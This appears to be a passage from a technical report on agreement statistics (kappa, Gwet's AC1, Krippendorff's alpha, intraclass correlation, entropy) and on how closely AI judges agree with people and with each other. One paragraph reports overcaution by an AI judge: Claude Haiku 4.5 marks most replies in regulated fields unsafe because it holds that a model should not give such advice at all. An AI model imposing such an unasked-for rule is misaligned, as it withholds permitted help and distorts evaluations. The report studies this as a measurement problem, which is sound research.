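The statistician Kilem Gwet argued that the paradox comes from the way kappa calculates chance agreement, and proposed a different calculation. If there are $K$ labels and $\pi_k$ is the share of all verdicts that use label $k$, then

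$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k (1 - \pi_k), \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that chance agreement cannot exceed 0.5 on this definition. It shrinks as one label becomes dominant. For the balanced set, AC1 and kappa are both 0.84. For the lopsided set, chance agreement ($p_e$) is only 0.113 and AC1 is 0.91. AC2 is a version for ordered scores that gives partial credit for near misses.

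AC1 is steadier than kappa but has the opposite weakness, because it can stay high even when the judges never agree on the rare label. If both judges passed the same 92 cases and never failed the same one, AC1 would still be 0.91. For A and the rubber stamp it is 0.94. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares agreement statistics and likewise shows that AC1 is very close to raw agreement when the judges agree only on the common label. AC1 is therefore a reasonable choice if both labels matter equally and one happens to be common, but a bad one for finding rare failures.

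*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values and that Landis and Koch's bands don't apply to them. If a team switches from kappa to AC1 and keeps its old threshold, that threshold will rule out almost nothing when the data are lopsided.

Another common remedy, PABAK, sets chance agreement at one half for any two-label task. The result is $2p_o - 1$, which is just raw agreement on a different scale and equals 0.84 for both example sets.

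### Weighted kappa for ordered scores

On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, but ordinary kappa counts them the same. Weighted kappa gives each pair of scores $i$ and $j$ a penalty $w_{ij}$. If $o_{ij}$ is the share of cases that got $i$ from one judge and $j$ from the other, and $e_{ij}$ is the share to expect from the judges' score frequencies alone, then

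$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}.$$

The penalty is usually the distance $|i-j|$, which gives linear weights, or its square, which gives quadratic weights.

The choice of weights can change kappa a lot. If two judges each use all five scores equally often, give identical scores on half the cases and differ by one point on the rest, ordinary kappa is 0.38, linear-weighted kappa is 0.69, and quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.88. Landis and Koch's bands label these values fair, substantial and almost perfect agreement, respectively. Anyone reporting weighted kappa therefore needs to state the weights.

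Weighting also treats a one-point gap the same wherever it falls on the scale. If the pass mark is 4, a disagreement between 3 and 4 changes the result, while one between 4 and 5 may not. When there is a pass mark, it makes sense to calculate agreement on passes and fails as well as on scores.

The prevalence problem also arises when most scores fall on one value. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated a system for extracting legal reasoning, and where one rating dominated, the weighted kappas indicated much weaker agreement than AC2 did. For a count that was spread over several values, the same annotators' weighted kappas were 0.91 and 0.85.

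### Panels: Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa handles two judges. For a panel of $R$ judges who each label every case, Fleiss' kappa starts from the share of pairs that agree. If $n_{ic}$ judges give case $i$ the label $c$, that share is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{R(R-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1).$$

A panel of five that splits four to one has six agreeing pairs out of ten, so $P_i$ is 0.6. Averaging $P_i$ over the cases gives the observed agreement $\bar{P}$. With $p_c$ as the share of all verdicts that use label $c$,

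$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_c p_c^2.$$

An average across pairs of judges can hide one very bad judge. Suppose three judges each pass half the cases. If two of them always agree and the third tosses a coin, the pairs agree on 100%, 50% and 50% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.33. If every pair agrees on two-thirds of cases, kappa is also 0.33. The first panel needs one judge replaced, while the second needs a better rubric or better judges, so reports should give each pair's agreement alongside the panel's overall coefficient.

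Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between two verdicts on the same case, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two verdicts in the data. The user chooses the distance. For labels, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and for numerical scores it is normally the squared difference. *Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers alpha for AI judges because it can handle missing verdicts, different numbers of judges per case and several kinds of scale. Missing verdicts are common because models sometimes refuse to answer or return something unreadable.

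With complete pass-or-fail verdicts, though, alpha is practically the same number as Fleiss' kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, give the exact relation for $N$ cases:

$$\alpha = \kappa_F + \frac{1 - \kappa_F}{NR}.$$

For three judges, 100 cases and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, Krippendorff's alpha differs from kappa by about 0.001. Reporting both therefore adds almost no evidence, and alpha has the same trouble with rare labels as kappa.

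The choice of cases can also distort alpha. Researchers often test an AI judge on hard cases by picking those on which human raters disagreed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that this selection itself lowers the human raters' alpha, which makes the gap between their alpha and the AI judge's hard to interpret. Its remedy is to remove each human rater from the group in turn, treat that person as the judge, and compare the AI judge's result with theirs. More generally, two coefficients are comparable only if they come from the same cases or from cases chosen in the same way.

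### A judge who always scores ten points lower

When judges score from 0 to 100, exact matches are rare, so researchers often use correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two judges' scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their rankings. Both correlations miss a constant difference in severity, because it doesn't change how far each score lies from the judge's own average.

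Correlation doesn't detect whether one judge consistently scores higher than another, an omission that may be harmless or serious. Suppose judge A gives five essays 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84, judge B gives them 66, 68, 70, 72 and 74, and the pass mark is 75. The correlation is perfect, yet A passes every student and B fails them all.

The *intraclass correlation* can take account of the constant difference. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out the usual model behind it, in which judge $j$'s score on case $i$ is

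$$x_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}.$$

The term $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is how good the case is, $r_j$ is how generous the judge is, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. Writing $\sigma_s^2$, $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variances of those three terms, there are two main forms:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

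The consistency form of the intraclass correlation leaves out differences in generosity, so it is 1 for the five essays. The absolute-agreement form counts those differences as disagreement, so it is 0.17. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a higher consistency figure is a sign of systematic bias between the raters.

Whether scores need consistency or absolute agreement depends on how they will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* says that when people rate photographs, consistency is enough for choosing the highest and lowest faces from average ratings, but selecting faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Similarly, a developer using AI judges to find the best of ten drafts needs only consistency, provided the same judge scores all ten, while a compliance check with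 a cut-off needs absolute agreement.

Either coefficient also depends on how much the cases vary. If the five essays had been further apart, with A giving 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 and B still ten points lower, the absolute-agreement figure would be 0.83 instead of 0.17, even though the gap between the judges' standards is the same. It therefore helps to report the average difference in points as well, because it is ten in both cases.

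Researchers also need to report whether the coefficient is for one judge or for the average of several. If a single judge has a consistency coefficient of 0.50, the average of five such judges has 0.83, so an unlabelled "ICC of 0.83" could describe either one judge or an average. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* traces ten forms of the coefficient to one classification from the 1990s, so they are easy to confuse.

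In real data too, a judge can rank items much as humans do but often give different scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI judges with human experts on ratings of legal search results, on a scale from 1 to 4. LLaMA2-70B gave the same score as the humans only 26% of the time, and its kappa of 0.07 was the lowest of the six. But its Spearman correlation was 0.68, second only to GPT-4o's 0.73. It probably put the documents in a sensible order but used the numbers differently, and a correction to its scale might remove much of the disagreement.

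Comparing coefficients in this way can also rule out the explanation that judges merely use the scale differently. *MÖVE* calculated alpha and Spearman's correlation for three AI judges on several measures. If scale use had been the only difference, the correlation should have been well above alpha. The two were nearly the same, so the judges also disagreed about which answers were better. Measuring how strict each judge is requires a model that estimates severity directly. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that Pearson's correlation, kappa and alpha showed broadly similar patterns but were little help in identifying where the disagreement came from.

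For the rankings of a whole panel there is Kendall's $W$. Each of $m$ judges ranks $n$ cases, and $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that case $i$ receives. If the judges agree, some cases collect very low totals and others very high ones. With no ties,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}.$$

$W$ is 1 if all the rankings are identical. Like the other rank measures, it is blind to constant differences in strictness. It can also look better than it is in a small panel, because it doesn't start from zero. When the average Spearman correlation between pairs is $\bar{\rho}$,

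$$W = \frac{1 + (m-1)\bar{\rho}}{m}.$$

Two judges whose rankings are unrelated therefore get a $W$ of 0.5, and three get 0.33. It is clearer to report $\bar{\rho}$.

### The entropy of a panel's verdicts

All the coefficients so far describe a whole set of cases. Someone who wants to repair a rubric needs to know which cases or rules split the panel. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, use *Shannon entropy* for this. If a share $P(y)$ of the panel gives verdict $y$ on a case, the entropy is

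$$H = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y).$$

The entropy of a panel's verdicts is 0 if the judges are unanimous and highest if they divide evenly. With five judges and logarithms to base 2, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 and a three-to-two split 0.97. We can rank rules from clearest to most disputed by averaging the entropy over each rule's cases. He et al. did this for 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, using five open models as the panel. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented (entropy above zero) in more than half of the scenarios.

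Entropy doesn't correct for chance agreement. A rule that almost every reply satisfies will have low entropy even if the judges never agree on which replies violate it. Entropy also doesn't show who dissented, so one judge who often disagrees with the rest can make every rule look ambiguous. And because it treats scores as unordered labels, a split between 4 and 5 counts the same as a split between 1 and 5.

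The share of cases with any dissent also grows with the size of the panel. Suppose each judge independently has a 10% chance of giving the less common verdict on every case. Two judges will then disagree on 18% of cases, a panel of five will have some dissent on 41%, and a panel of ten will have some on 65%. Such figures are comparable only between panels of the same size.

### Ties

Many AI judges compare two answers and may call a tie. Researchers have to decide how to count ties before calculating agreement, and that decision can matter more than the choice of coefficient.

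In *MindTailor* (2026), three pairs of AI judges agreed on 66%, 71% and 76% of comparisons when ties counted as a third label. On comparisons that neither judge called a tie, they agreed on 82%, 86% and 91%. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) instead counts a tie as agreement with any verdict, so a judge that always answered "tie" would agree perfectly with every other judge. For one comparison, this rule raised the agreement between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 from 30.5% to 86.5%.

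Leaving ties out is more defensible, but it discards the close comparisons, where judges are most likely to differ. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports agreement between GPT-4 and human experts both ways. Agreement was 66% over 1,343 votes with ties included and 85% over the 859 votes without ties, so excluding ties removed more than a third of the votes. If chance agreement is one-third with three labels and one-half with two, kappa is about 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without.

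### Why raw agreement and kappa differed so much in one large study

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges from nine providers on three public benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, every judge's exact-match rate with the human labels was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact-match rate of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

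Chance agreement is too low to explain the gap between an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. MT-Bench's labels divide fairly evenly between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, and Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one-third. At that level, an exact match of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 0.69, which is impossible with evenly divided human labels because chance agreement is then exactly one-third whatever the judge does.

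More likely, the two figures differ because they cover different comparisons. The exact-match figure leaves out every comparison that the human labelled a tie, while kappa was probably calculated with ties included. If chance agreement is one-third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to raw agreement of 67%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. If kappa does include ties, leaving them out of the exact-match figure accounts for roughly half of the 34-point gap, and kappa's correction for chance accounts for the other half.

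The average gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks, at about 24 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can spot the objectively correct answer, and about 10 on RewardBench, which has pairs of good and bad answers. Norman and colleagues put this down to less balanced labels, since in their view balanced labels raise chance agreement. The formula implies the reverse, as the two sets of 100 cases show. For given values of $p_o$ and $p_e$, the gap is

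$$p_o - \kappa = (1 - p_o)\,\frac{p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

With two balanced labels, the gap between percent agreement and kappa equals the disagreement rate. On RewardBench, the judges disagreed with the labels on about 9% of pairs on average, so the expected gap is about nine points. The gap was small mainly because the judges matched the labels so often.

Exact match is still a poor measure of agreement, and the raw figures in Norman and colleagues' study still matter. Two judges each gave nearly identical verdicts in repeated runs but strongly favoured answers in one position. The clearest example is Qwen 3 8B, whose repeated runs agreed with an alpha of 0.992. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench ones. Repeating the same prompt can't detect this bias, because the bias is the same in every run.

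The rankings of judges also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the 20th-highest on JudgeBench. All 21 kappas on MT-Bench were between 0.376 and 0.511, so a small difference could move a judge several places. The benchmarks also test different abilities, and a judge that is good at predicting which answer people prefer may not recognise a correct proof.

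The study compares the judges only with human labels, so it doesn't show how often the judges agree with one another. When judges choose between two answers, two judges who each match 85% of the labels could agree with each other on anywhere from 70% to 100% of cases.

### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on AI judges and found that few explained how they handled ties or missing verdicts. They mainly advise deciding what kind of verdict the judges give before choosing a coefficient. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for scientific assistants, is a good example. It uses kappa with confidence intervals for yes-or-no criteria, quadratic-weighted kappa for an ordered scale, and Spearman's correlation and the average error for continuous scores.

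For pass-or-fail verdicts, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation all have the same value, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence. Kappa is worth adding because it equals that value when the judges have the same pass rate and is closer to zero when they don't. In the earlier example, where A passed 80 cases and B passed 50 of those 80, the correlation is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40.

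The table of counts is the most useful, because a reader can calculate all of these statistics from it. It also shows which judge is stricter and whether the judges agree on the rare label as well as the common one.

If judges may answer "cannot assess", researchers must also decide how to count those answers. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example in which a judge and a person each give that answer on 20 cases out of 100. Dropping the 30 cases where at least one of them gave it produces a kappa of 0.42, counting the answer as a fail produces 0.39, and keeping it as a third label produces 0.37. Dropping the cases is reasonable if somebody else will decide them, but researchers should then report what share of cases remains.

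When a rubric has several criteria, evaluators also need to say how they combined the agreement figures. Suppose a judge's agreement with people has a kappa of 0.9 on a common criterion and 0.2 on a rare one. The average is 0.55, but pooling all the verdicts before calculating gives a kappa between 0.85 and 0.9. In the safety evaluation where kappa was the preferred statistic, three AI judges averaged 0.66 against a human consensus, but the figures for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A team that saw only the average could easily keep using a criterion that didn't work.

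Confidence intervals should account for verdicts that are not independent. If a judge misreads one answer, for example, it may get all ten criteria wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a *cluster bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole cases at random, with all their verdicts, and recalculates the coefficient each time. The spread of the results gives the interval. Resampling single verdicts would usually make the interval too narrow.

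Norman and colleagues would make a chance-corrected coefficient the headline figure and add two checks, repeating each judgment at least three times and swapping the order of the answers. For a panel, Rao and Callison-Burch suggest one overall coefficient and a table of counts for each judge. The choice of coefficient then depends on the question:

| Question | Statistic | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
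| How often do two judges give the same verdict? | Raw agreement | Judges who pass nearly everything agree by default |
| Do two judges pass and fail the same cases more than their pass rates would produce? | Cohen's kappa | Falls when one label is rare, and mixes strictness with other disagreement |
| Do judges agree when one label is common and the rare one has no special importance? | Gwet's AC1, or AC2 for ordered scores | Stays high even if they never agree on the rare label |
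| How close are two judges on a short ordered scale? | Weighted kappa | Depends heavily on the weights |
| Does a panel agree when every judge labels every case? | Fleiss' kappa | Hides a single bad judge |
| Does a panel agree when some verdicts are missing? | Krippendorff's alpha | Depends on the chosen distance, and falls when one label is rare |
| Do judges give the same numerical scores? | Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | Depends on how varied the cases are |
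| Would judges agree if they were equally strict? | Intraclass correlation, consistency | Ignores constant differences, and depends on how varied the cases are |
| Do judges put cases in the same order? | Spearman's correlation, or Kendall's $W$ for a panel | Ignores constant differences, and $W$ is well above zero for unrelated rankings |
| Which cases or rules divide the panel? | Entropy | Has no correction for chance and doesn't show who dissented |

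## How closely do current AI judges agree?

Published measurements of agreement between AI judges range from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Much of that range comes from what researchers measured. Judges agree far more on which systems are best overall than on single cases, and more on whether a chatbot refused a request than on whether its answer was safe. Agreement also depends on which judges are compared, and some disagreement is random, since the same judge can give different verdicts on the same case. Most of the judges in these studies are models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may agree more closely.

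### Rankings and single cases

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a test built from Brazil's written exams for prospective judges, reports one of the highest levels of agreement. Twenty-three language models answered 74 questions, 16 of which asked for a complete civil or criminal judgment. Four AI judges (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) scored every answer from 0 to 10 against the examiners' official rubric. Kendall's $W$ for the four rankings of the models, based on each judge's average scores, was 0.984, equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.98 between pairs of judges. Leaving out any one judge moved no model by more than two places.

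Pires and colleagues calculated $W$ from the rankings, so it tells us little about how closely the judges agreed on any single answer. Averaging over many answers removes most of a judge's random error. To see how much, suppose that all of a system's answers are equally good, that the systems' quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$, and that each judge adds its own independent error to each answer, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. The correlation between two judges' average scores over $n$ answers is then

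$$r_n = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}.$$

If $\sigma_s$ is 1.4 points and $\sigma_e$ is 2 points, two judges' scores for single answers correlate at only 0.33, but their averages over 74 answers correlate at 0.97. Two judges can therefore disagree substantially on individual answers and still produce almost the same ranking.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that recur. If a judge is biased against a system's writing style, it will mark down most of that system's answers and the average will be too low. A bias like this may explain why Claude Opus 4.5 ranked DeepSeek-V3.2 three places lower than the panel did. Rankings also don't show differences in how severely judges score. Gemini 3 Pro scored the 15 best systems 0.86 points higher on average than GPT-5.1 did. With a pass mark of 6, Gemini 3 Pro would have passed five systems and GPT-5.1 three.

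The systems in Magis-Bench were also fairly easy to rank, with average scores spread from 1.82 to 6.97. Judges' rankings don't always agree so well. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6) ranked the same ten models on public benchmarks. Agreement was measured by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of systems that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval, but from 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard. When $\tau$ is 0.42, two judges disagree about which system is better in 29% of pairs. The lowest $\tau$ in Magis-Bench was 0.897, which means the two judges disagreed on about 5% of pairs. A length limit had cut off some of the longer Arena-Hard answers, so the low figures may partly reflect differences in how the judges treated unfinished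 answers.

*MÖVE*, the benchmark for the German public sector, gives a more typical picture of agreement on single cases. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each scored 200 answers on every measure. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42 for noise sensitivity (whether distracting material causes errors in an answer), 0.51 for faithfulness to the source text, and 0.55 for matching topics. For factual correctness, it was 0.55 on summaries and 0.68 on answers to questions. Only factual correctness on answers to questions reached the conventional minimum of 0.67.

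The same judges produced both figures for factual correctness, using the same measure. *MÖVE* attributes the difference to answers to questions being short and easy to check, whereas judges have more leeway in deciding whether a summary is accurate. That seems right, though alpha would also be higher for the answers if they varied more in quality than the summaries did.

### What the judge has to decide

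AI judges can agree closely on single cases if the things they check are narrow enough. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, tested AI models on questions that Korean internet users had asked about pictures. Each question had its own checklist of one to five items. For example, for a photograph of a worm-like sea creature, the judge checked whether the answer gave the correct name and made clear that the animal was a snail. Four judges from OpenAI and Google scored 250 answers, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.867.

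Alpha was this high partly because Choi and colleagues took 50 answers from each fifth of the score range, which gave them as many very good and very bad answers as middling ones. If the answers' real quality had varied half as much and the judges had made the same errors, alpha would have been about 0.62, still higher than four of the five figures in *MÖVE*.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compared several criteria on the same replies. Two of its six judges came from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other four were Llama 3.3 70B, Command A, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini had written replies to two sets of requests. The first set contained 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone. The second contained 56 requests about violence,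 self-harm, crime and similar subjects. For each reply, the judges answered six yes-or-no questions without seeing a model answer. The results for the English replies were:

| Question about the reply | Regulated advice: alpha | Raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | 0.40 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 95.5% |
| Is the reply helpful? | 0.19 | 90.1% | 0.78 | 90.2% |
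| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 73.8% | 0.60 | 92.0% |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 77.1% | 0.52 | 77.2% |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 82.2% | 0.52 | 80.6% |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 85.4% | 0.03 | 53.8% |

Raw agreement on helpfulness was 90% in both sets, but alpha was 0.19 for the replies giving regulated advice and 0.78 for the replies about violence. Nearly all the regulated-advice replies counted as helpful, so the judges would have agreed on most of them by chance. The replies about violence were more mixed, and the judges mostly agreed on which ones were helpful.

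The alpha of −0.04 for safety is worse than chance, but one judge that interprets the rule differently can push alpha below zero even if the other five always agree. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the replies in regulated fields unsafe because, in its view, a language model shouldn't give advice in those fields at all. Six judges form 15 pairs, and each judge belongs to five of them. If five judges passed every reply and the sixth failed 79% of them, raw agreement would be 74% and alpha about −0.15.

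The alpha of 0.40 for refusals is hard to interpret for another reason. Alpha and the raw agreement together imply that the judges saw a refusal in only a handful of about 1,800 verdicts, so one or two different answers would have changed alpha a lot. The alpha of 0.03 for cultural sensitivity in the second set is more worrying. Raw agreement was only 54%, about what chance would produce, so the low alpha can't be explained by one label being very common. The judges seem to have interpreted the question differently. Gemini treated any mention of a cultural detail as enough in some verdicts, but looked for stereotyping or discrimination in others.

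Agreement on the safety of regulated advice was also near zero in the Arabic, Hindi and Telugu translations. For violence and crime, agreement fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Gemini failed one Hindi reply for lacking warnings but passed the English original, which lacked them too. The judges differed just as widely on the requests themselves. When sorting the English requests for regulated advice into safe, unsafe and "dual-use" (open to both good and bad uses), Llama called 81% of them safe and Gemma called 13% safe.

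Sachdeva and Boudol's survey showed that verdicts on hate speech also depend on the question asked. Two moderation systems that use the same model may therefore get quite different verdicts if one prompts it about specific acts, such as calls for violence, and the other prompts it for the general label "hate speech".

Gupta and Kumar (2026) likewise concluded in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* that the criterion matters more than the judge. They had four judges rate summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and put a margin around each rating wide enough to include the human score with a chosen probability. On average, the margin covered about three of the five possible scores for relevance but 4.9 for fluency and factual consistency, so ratings on those two criteria ruled out almost none of the possible human scores.

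*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* also found that different judges tended to have wide margins on the same documents, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.38, and took this as a sign that some documents are harder to judge. The method doesn't really support that, because its formula puts the margin the same number of points above and below every rating, and the margin looks narrower only when the end of the scale cuts it off. With a margin of two points on a five-point scale, a rating of 3 leaves all five scores possible and a rating of 1 leaves three. Judges who give a document similar ratings will therefore get margins of similar width, however hard the document is to judge.

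### Which judges are on the panel

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a patch meant to make modified versions of open models safer. The judges were three open models, Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). On most of the tests, the judges decided whether a model had refused a request or complied with it.

The three judges were unanimous on only 22.4% of 275,966 responses, less than the 25% expected if each had picked one of two labels at random. Qwen and Llama agreed on 53.5% of responses, Llama and Gemma on 49.0%, and Qwen and Gemma, the largest and smallest, on 36.2%. These rates imply that the judges gave three different labels on about 6% of responses. There were only two labels to choose from, so some of the disagreement probably comes from judges that failed to follow the instructions.

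The disagreement was large enough to change the study's conclusions. On four modified versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the patch raised the average safety score by 1.3 points out of 100 according to the majority verdicts. When a single judge scored the same responses, the score rose by 2.5 points with Gemma, rose by 0.3 with Qwen, and fell by 3.8 with Llama. Han and Takahashi used the majority for this reason. But when three judges agree this rarely, the majority verdict also depends heavily on which three models are used.

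The judges' small size probably explains some of the disagreement, but the questions were also difficult. The three judges were unanimous more often on multiple-choice tests than on open-ended ones. Another AI model checked samples of the majority verdicts and agreed with 95% of those on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but with only 53% of those on open-ended requests for help with cyberattacks.

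More capable judges disagree too, including successive versions of the same model. In Ayyagari's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 ordered about five of the 45 pairs of systems differently on Arena-Hard. Ayyagari also listed 15 comparisons with an expected winner, usually because one model was newer, more expensive or higher on public leaderboards. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the expected winner in 12 of them in all ten runs, but only eight of those 12 were confirmed by every judge that evaluated them. Repeating the test with Gemini alone would not have revealed that the other four results depended on the choice of judge.

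### How much of the disagreement is noise?

Running each judge several times on the same cases makes it possible to calculate how much of the disagreement between two judges comes from each judge's own inconsistency and how much comes from a difference in standards.

Suppose that judge 1 passes a certain case with probability $p$ each time it runs, and judge 2 passes it with probability $q$. If the runs are independent, the two judges disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Judge 1 gives different verdicts in two of its own runs with probability $2p(1-p)$, and judge 2 with probability $2q(1-q)$. Write $D_{12}$, $D_{11}$ and $D_{22}$ for the averages of these three probabilities over all cases. A little algebra gives

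$$D_{12} - \frac{D_{11} + D_{22}}{2} = \text{average of } (p-q)^2.$$

The right-hand side is zero only if both judges have the same chance of passing each case, which is a reasonable definition of applying the same standard. The baseline is therefore the average of the two judges' self-disagreement rates. If judge 1 disagrees with itself on 12% of cases and judge 2 on 8%, they should disagree with each other on 10% even if their standards are identical. If they disagree on 20%, the other 10 percentage points come from a difference in standards.

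This baseline of self-disagreement can be high. *Rating Roulette* ran three open models three times each with the same prompt and settings. On SummaC, a set of summaries that are either consistent or inconsistent with their source, self-agreement (alpha) was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. On MT-Bench it was lower, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 in the same order. Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of MT-Bench comparisons.

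A judge whose scores vary this much between runs can't agree closely with any other judge. The correlation between single runs of two judges can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$, where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the judges' reliabilities over repeated runs. For Llama and Qwen on SummaC, that limit is about 0.51. If their measured correlation were 0.45, almost all of the shortfall from 1 would be due to noise, though someone might mistake it for evidence that the two judges had very different standards.

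A model's *temperature* controls how much chance enters its choice of words, and setting it to zero turns off the randomness. This did not improve accuracy on SummaC in *Rating Roulette*, where accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in an average run with random sampling. The paper presents this as a real loss in accuracy, but the differences are no larger than the normal variation between runs. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

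Temperature zero also doesn't remove all the noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, to choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions, and repeated every comparison 50 times. At the default temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. At temperature zero, this share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan suspects that the remaining variation comes from how the provider's computers process requests, for example by grouping them in batches.

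Yagubyan interprets the 13.6% to mean that one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. The true figure is higher, because either run could produce the minority verdict. If 10% of a judge's verdicts on a question go against the majority, two runs will differ 18% of the time. Across Yagubyan's questions, two runs would differ roughly a fifth of the time. On about half of the questions, the judges almost always repeated their verdict, but on the other half, nearly a quarter of verdicts went against the majority.

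Fifty repetitions remove most of this noise, so the two judges' majority verdicts are a fairer test of whether they apply the same standard. They agreed on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%, with a kappa of 0.51. In three of the seven disagreements, GPT-4.1 mini called a tie and GPT-4o mini picked a winner. With so few questions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 58% to 88%. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so the judges would probably agree more often on ordinary pairs. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in five of 20 tests, about as often as switching judges did.

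In *MÖVE*, noise, meaning the variation when a judge scores the same answers again, accounts for only a small part of the disagreement between judges. When GPT-4o mini scored the same answers ten times, the standard deviation of its scores was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the measure. The standard deviation across the three judges was between 0.100 and 0.221, about two to four times as large. Variances, unlike standard deviations, add up, so they give a better comparison. If the other two judges are about as consistent as GPT-4o mini, noise explains roughly 18% of the variance between judges on faithfulness and 6% on noise sensitivity.

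The rest of the disagreement seems to come from a difference in standards, which running the judges again would not reduce. On faithfulness, GPT-4o mini marked down answers unless the causal link was explicit in the source, even if they matched the reference answer exactly. Llama accepted answers that followed from the source.

AI judges that reliably repeat their own verdicts can disagree with each other as much as judges that don't. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and measured how often two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison. On Arena-Hard, the rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Haiku, the most consistent of the four on this benchmark, was also the judge that differed from the other five on the safety of regulated advice.

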